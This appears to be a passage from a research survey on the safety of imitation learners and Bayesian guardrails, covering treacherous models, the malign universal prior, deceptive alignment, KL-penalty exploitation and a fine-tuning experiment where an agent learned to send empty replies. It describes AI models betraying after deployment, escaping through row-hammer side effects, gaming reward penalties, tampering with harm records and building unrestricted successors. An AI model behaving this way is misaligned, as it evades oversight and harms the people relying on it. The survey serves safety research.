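Demski thought the timing of queries was probably the deal-breaker. A treacherous model in the top set can't choose the imitator's action, but it can force a query by disagreeing. It might do so when the human is likely to answer badly, or when asking is dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops to ask for help during an emergency manoeuvre. Even a harmless-looking request has some effect on the world, and a capable enough model might find one that leads to catastrophe.

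Theorems 4 and 5 exclude this possibility by assuming fairness, which means the environment can't react to who chose an action. Asking the demonstrator then has no effect beyond the action the demonstrator takes. The delayed car breaks that assumption. Kosoy made the same point in the 2021 discussion, arguing that a user taking an action and an AI taking it are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. One reply to Demski was that the first such system should design its successor and not drive cars. This avoids urgent decisions but leaves the subtler effects of asking.

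Kosoy also warned that a malign hypothesis might do harm through the physical side effects of its computation. The imitator has to run every model in the top set, including the treacherous ones. Demski's example is a row-hammer attack, in which a program reads certain memory cells so intensively that it changes the contents of neighbouring ones. A model that escaped this way could do harm even if the imitator did not follow its predictions. Kosoy thought the best available defence was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. Cohen agreed that the theorems do not rule out this kind of harm.

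*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), an informal paper that proves no theorem, gives some reason to think such attacks are unlikely. Cohen and Hutter consider a process inside a predictor that aims to make the predictor's outputs accurate. Engineers build computers so that ordinary computations don't have unintended effects on the outside world, so the process will never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest explanation is that they can't, which leaves the process no reason to look for a way to cause such effects. This argument is plausible for a process that cares only about accuracy. A treacherous model, however, could have any goal and any beliefs, with some loss of prior weight.

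### How plausible are treacherous models?

The number of queries depends heavily on how much prior weight treacherous models have. In 2021, Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to betray. Christiano replied that the honest model could still be longer, since a short treacherous program might generate the longer honest one and then run it. He added that if Cohen's guess were correct, no special algorithm would be needed, because developers could use the simplest model that fits. Cohen accepted this and described the work on inner alignment as insurance against being wrong.

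Treacherous models that consist of the honest program plus extra code are a lesser worry. Each added bit halves a model's weight, so all such variants together have at most about as much weight as the honest model. Treacherous models could outweigh the honest model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ only if some of them made the same predictions with a much shorter program.

Christiano had proposed such a route in 2016. A hypothesis can describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings realize that a predictor somewhere may be simulating them and acting on their output. They choose at random among situations where important decisions depend on a predictor, and broadcast the data that such a predictor would see. Some broadcasts will happen to match the data from our world, so their hypothesis will gain credence. The beings can later use that credence to insert a few harmful predictions.

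This hypothesis could be shorter than an honest one for the same data, because the honest one must also specify where in the universe the data come from, which takes many bits. The beings narrow the search by considering only important places. Kosoy at first thought that a high ratio of treacherous to honest weight would mean that we live in a malign simulation. Kosoy later conceded that this was a mistake, because the saving in bits favors the treacherous hypothesis even if it is false.

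Cohen and Hutter answer that the hypothesis doesn't need the beings. They consider "the data are a sample from important and exploitable worlds" much simpler than "intelligent beings are sampling from important and exploitable worlds", because it makes the same predictions without the beings. Both hypotheses still have to specify which important world and which location within it, so including the beings doesn't make that part simpler. The beings must also be willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they could never verify. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

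The strength of this rebuttal depends on whether a short program can define "important and exploitable" directly. If the definition is long, a short program that evolves beings who work it out could still get more weight in the prior, just as a short program can generate a long one. The effort required may not deter those beings either. According to the discussion of Cohen's 2021 essay *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the plan would take only a tiny fraction of a civilization's energies, even if it took a billion billion years of effort. As for our own lives, Christiano had already written in 2021 that a good prediction algorithm may need to reason about which parts of reality matter, even if reality itself doesn't work that way.

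A separate difficulty, raised in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the prior over all programs is uncomputable, so the simulated beings could not run it or simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for them to search for its users. This objection is weaker against a predictor with a limited model class, because beings with enough computing power could simulate it.

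Cohen and Hutter adapt the deceptive alignment argument, which concerns neural networks, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and coauthors. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network gives more probability to what the human did. A hidden optimizer, or subagent, might realize this and imitate well so that training leaves its parameters alone, then pursue its real goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and coauthors said only that this might happen and took their examples from reinforcement learning.

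Cohen and Hutter first object that a subagent has little reason to acquire these beliefs. Training favours it only for producing accurate predictions, and it never observes its output changing the world. It could predict just as well while believing that its world ends with the current computation. To plan across training and deployment, it would need to believe that its world lasts longer and have a view of which future process counts as itself, and neither belief helps it predict.

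Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to calculate what the human would do, and during training the subagent's only useful task is to approve the result, which takes no intelligence. Training would tend to replace the subagent with a fixed approval and put its parameters to better use. The subagent could not prevent this, because it can only approve or reveal itself, and neither choice lets it control changes to many parameters. The argument is weaker if the subagent shares all its parameters with the part that imitates, though they expect its separate abilities to fade with disuse. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

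The paper also answers four other arguments: that a process directing the predictor's attention would seize resources to predict better (Yudkowsky, 2008), that an imitator would learn to pursue human goals optimally (Krueger, 2019), that it would continue a story in which it is a superintelligence (Branwen, 2022), and that the part of it that simulates human planning would start making its own plans (Yudkowsky, 2023).

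Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator should be safe because it should imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation. But a treacherous model also imitates humans well until it turns against them, so the argument assumes much of what is in dispute.

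When Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that people have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, which is little evidence of what they would do if they could. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in gaining more power long before world takeover, and that a good imitator would too. Barnett thought many people would accept ten trillion dollars without anyone's consent. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he expected them to be weak. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would be weak, because developers train imitators on the writing of almost everyone, and such systems can use tools and search faster than any person. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want humanity to die out, and that an imitator could learn from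 them. None of the theorems would rule this out, since they only guarantee behaviour close to the demonstrator's.

Demski complained in 2021 that researchers spend too much effort rebutting particular stories about how hidden optimizers might arise. In Demski's view, they lack a positive argument that such optimizers won't arise, and rebutting individual stories doesn't provide one. A commenter replied that working out how malign a learner's prior is does address the core problem. That is certainly true for Kosoy's bound, because someone has to supply a value for ε before the learner starts.

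## Does the guarantee survive neural networks, unfamiliar situations and attempts to exceed the demonstrator?

The theorems about the imitator assume that its model class contains an exact model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible, because no computational model will match a real person perfectly. They do not analyse a class that contains only a close approximation, but they think it plausible that events that are unlikely under the best approximation will also be unlikely under the imitator.

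A close approximation could still drop out of the top set. Suppose a treacherous model fits the demonstrator better than the best honest model does by an average of 0.001 nats per observed action (one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7). After 20,000 observed actions, the odds have moved against the honest model by a factor of about 500 million, and they keep moving with further observations. The odds can't keep moving against the true demonstrator in this way, because no model predicts its actions better on average than its own probabilities do.

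In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suspected that a better result would need to drop the realizability assumption. Kosoy hoped to do this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. Christiano was unsure whether it would work.

### One network and no ranking

Bayes' rule compares every model in the class. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from one network and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce its errors. It ends with a single model and no ranking of the alternatives. Hubinger argued that a local search like this finds whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach. If that model is treacherous, it doesn't help that an honest one exists elsewhere in the class.

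Cohen expected that any search good enough to produce general intelligence would consider every model a human could think of, perhaps inside a single network. Hubinger disagreed, pointing out that evolution produced intelligent predictors without being one itself.

Kosoy suggested several substitutes for the missing posterior. Developers could train several networks from different random starting points and check how well they agree. They could estimate confidence from the mathematics of very wide networks. Or they could train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder that is.

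Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that larger ones vary even less. Another commenter also worried that if all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, they will agree and the imitator won't ask for help. They would still trust an ensemble more than a single network. Cohen agreed that errors might be correlated and said the claim to have solved inner alignment held only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so keeping all the plausible ones running could also require far more computation for each decision.

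Kosoy also proposed training a network to know when to ask. It would practise on artificial worlds, drawn from a prior that favours simple ones, where a bad prediction harms nobody. Asking would earn 0, and predicting would earn

1 − (1 − a) × max over i of [ (p_i + b) / (q_i + b) ]

where p_i is the probability the network gives to outcome i, q_i is the true probability, and a and b are constants between 0 and 1. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving a probability of 0.5 to something impossible costs about 45. Like the imitator's minimum rule, this reward discourages overestimates.

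Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward might not pursue it. A deceptive network could behave well until it recognized the real world. Kosoy answered that if the real world is drawn from the same prior as the artificial ones, the network can't tell them apart. If it behaved well in n artificial worlds, each lasting as long as the deployment, the probability of failure would then be about 1/n. Hubinger thought any competitive system would have enough information to tell them apart, since any text from the internet would reveal things like the year. Kosoy concluded that Hubinger was objecting to realizability, not to neural networks as such.

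### A reward-seeking agent tied to an imitator

After training a language model to predict human text, developers usually use reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that score well. The score only roughly reflects what they want, so they may add a penalty for moving away from the original predictive model, called the base policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the agent from the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty gives weak protection when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models' predictions.

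Suppose a person would never send out the customer database, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that sends it out 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows how far an agent can exploit such doubts in a new situation. Let ξ be a Bayesian imitator whose class contains all programs, with a prior that halves for each bit of length. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Then for any value v below the best the agent could expect to achieve, there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

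KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))

in bits, over the agent's whole remaining life. Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's utility function, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. If the agent simply adds up its rewards, K(U) is tiny, and K(E) is small for any event that is easy to describe. The last term is harder to interpret, but a suitable choice of v can make the product simpler.

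The proof uses the same kind of construction that protects the pessimistic agent, but with the opposite effect. Each model in the class has a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the high-reward policy. The copy's program is longer by at most the number of bits in the bound. Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative weights of the model and its copy until E happens, because their predictions are the same. If the extra length is 30 bits, the copies hold at least about a billionth of the imitator's weight when E happens. Switching to the high-reward policy then adds at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, to the agent's total divergence from the imitator, however long the agent goes on acting.

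The person's good behaviour in the training data doesn't prevent this, and more data barely helps. Data makes this harder only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

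Other penalties can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If designers limit this distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the base policy copies the person perfectly.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real network has a similar weakness by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The fine-tuned model played a teacher, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

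The unmodified model also served as the base policy. The researchers first tried a standard penalty, but it stopped constraining the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. They therefore built in a hard limit on the KL divergence over a whole conversation, set at 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

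With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent's first few empty replies used much of the budget, but after that the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so later ones used little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the agents moved towards empty replies with moderate success.

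With a 10-nat budget, an agent can always produce a pattern that the base model would produce in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. The agents' behavior therefore probably differed more from real people's than from the base model's. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget left silences about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's over the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time.

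This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm that high-reward strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever reward it earns.

The experiment also reflects the models available at the time. In the version published in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues still described current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and said that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty tying them to a predictive base policy. Models have become much more capable since then, so their weakness is less reassuring. The theorem matters for current models only where developers still rely on such a penalty.

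### Replacing the base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose using the 2022 imitator as the base policy instead, on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do." As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum rule never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so keeping the first within a budget also keeps the second within it. If the person would never send the database, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and the penalty for any chance of sending it is infinite.

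The size of the budget still matters for actions that the demonstrator would take rarely rather than never. A budget of 21 nats would let an agent take with certainty an action that the demonstrator would take one time in a billion.

The imitator's probabilities may also add up to so little that no policy fits the budget, and the agent must then be free to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues find the 2022 theorem that limits the imitator's queries encouraging. But that theorem covers an imitator acting on its own, and an agent seeking reward may bring about quite different situations.

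Cohen and Hutter could not test their proposal because they had no practical approximation of the imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of neural networks might be a step toward one. Where a catastrophe is possible, however, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant kinds of plausible model. Correlated errors among the networks would undermine that argument.

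### Other ways to decide when to ask

Plaut and colleagues' learner uses a measure of distance between situations instead of a posterior over programs, and asks for help when the current situation is unlike any it has seen. They assume what they call local generalization, which means that knowledge carries over between similar situations but less reliably as the distance between them grows. They also assume a known class of policies that satisfies standard conditions for learning.

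Under these assumptions, the number of queries and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The mentor in this comparison starts from the same place as the agent but has a separate history, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the first step also loses reward at every later step.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on lost reward over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10.

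Much also depends on the distance measure. Two camera images of a junction may differ in only a few pixels even though one shows a red light and the other a green one. A measure that counted differing pixels would treat them as close, so the learner would not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues' approach therefore replaces Cohen and Hutter's problem of choosing a good prior with that of choosing a good distance measure.

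*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the imitator's top set to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Here, each hypothesis is a theory of the world. A guardrail takes the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the top set, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk.

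This method needs no demonstrator, but it needs data about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. It also assumes that the true theory is in the class, which is a stronger assumption when the theory must describe the world and not just one person. If the true theory is missing, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to it when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an agent whose actions change what it sees doesn't get such observations.

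The top set offers some protection against tampering. Under one theory, an alarm might mean that harm has occurred, and under another, that someone has recorded harm. The two theories agree until somebody interferes with the record, so both remain in the top set if α is small enough. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions, whose average rewards depended on a hidden ten-bit string, one of 1,024 possibilities. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards low. With α close to one, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did roughly as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions. In this game, the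 theorem gives 99% assurance only if α is below about 10⁻⁵, so designers who want the guarantee have to accept a very cautious guardrail.

They point out that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent proposing the actions might also learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

The agent of Ebtekar and Cohen is never the first to trigger an event E as long as L, the largest loss its prior allows for, is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C, where C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L that the designers need. Their bound on the expected number of times the agent defers for safety grows with L too:

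L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)

where w is the prior weight of the true world and γ is the discount factor. If L is a million, w is one in a million and γ is 0.99, the bound is about 1.4 billion. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which seem to share the prior's preference for simplicity, could approximate their agent, but they have not tested this.

### Going beyond the demonstrator

A system that leaves every new kind of event to a human has trouble doing anything a human can't. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, like the pessimistic agent, can't tell good novelty from bad, so if a simple program can recognize an achievement beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent won't reach it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, and that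 a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop the successor. Cohen and colleagues expect an agent tied to the 2022 imitator to be somewhat superhuman, but less capable than an unrestricted one.

A commenter on the 2021 post argued that a pure imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if another method produced superhuman systems. A possible answer is iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an imitator on problems too large for one person, and a new imitator learns to reproduce what the whole team does. The person then works with copies of the new imitator, and the process repeats.

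The commenter worried that the system would drift further from the person in every round. Cohen thought the bounds should chain together but "would definitely grow." The growth is mild for actions that the team being imitated would never take, because the remaining risk is that the true demonstrator drops out of the top set in some round, and the total chance of that is at most the sum of the chances in each round. But a team may do things that none of its members would do alone.

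Theorem 5's guarantee weakens very quickly when the theorem is applied repeatedly to events that are unlikely but not impossible. In the travel agency example, one round requires the event's probability to be below about e^(−6×10¹⁹), and two rounds would require it to be below roughly exp(−e^(2×10¹⁹)).

The still unproved bound that limits the increase to a factor of 1 + ε would grow much more slowly when applied repeatedly. Even so, if the factor applied once for each copy in a team of 1,000, an ε of 1% would allow the probability to rise about 21,000-fold. Christiano thought that ε might have to be as small as 1/N for N copies, which would keep the total factor below 2.72.

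Kosoy was more optimistic and saw amplification as equivalent to running the same imitator for longer. Designers would have to make the imitator more cautious, with limited drawbacks. But Kosoy also expected that after enough rounds the team would be too complex for any model to simulate exactly. Realizability would then fail even if it had held for the original person, and infra-Bayesianism would again be needed.

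Copies could also outdo people just by working faster. The 2022 theorems allow for a demonstrator who learns over time, but no human has ever done a thousand years' worth of work, and it is unclear who could answer the queries of a copy that had.

Christiano doubted that even a perfect simulation of people consulting copies of themselves would be aligned. Another commenter thought amplification would probably fail because humans themselves have bad safety properties.
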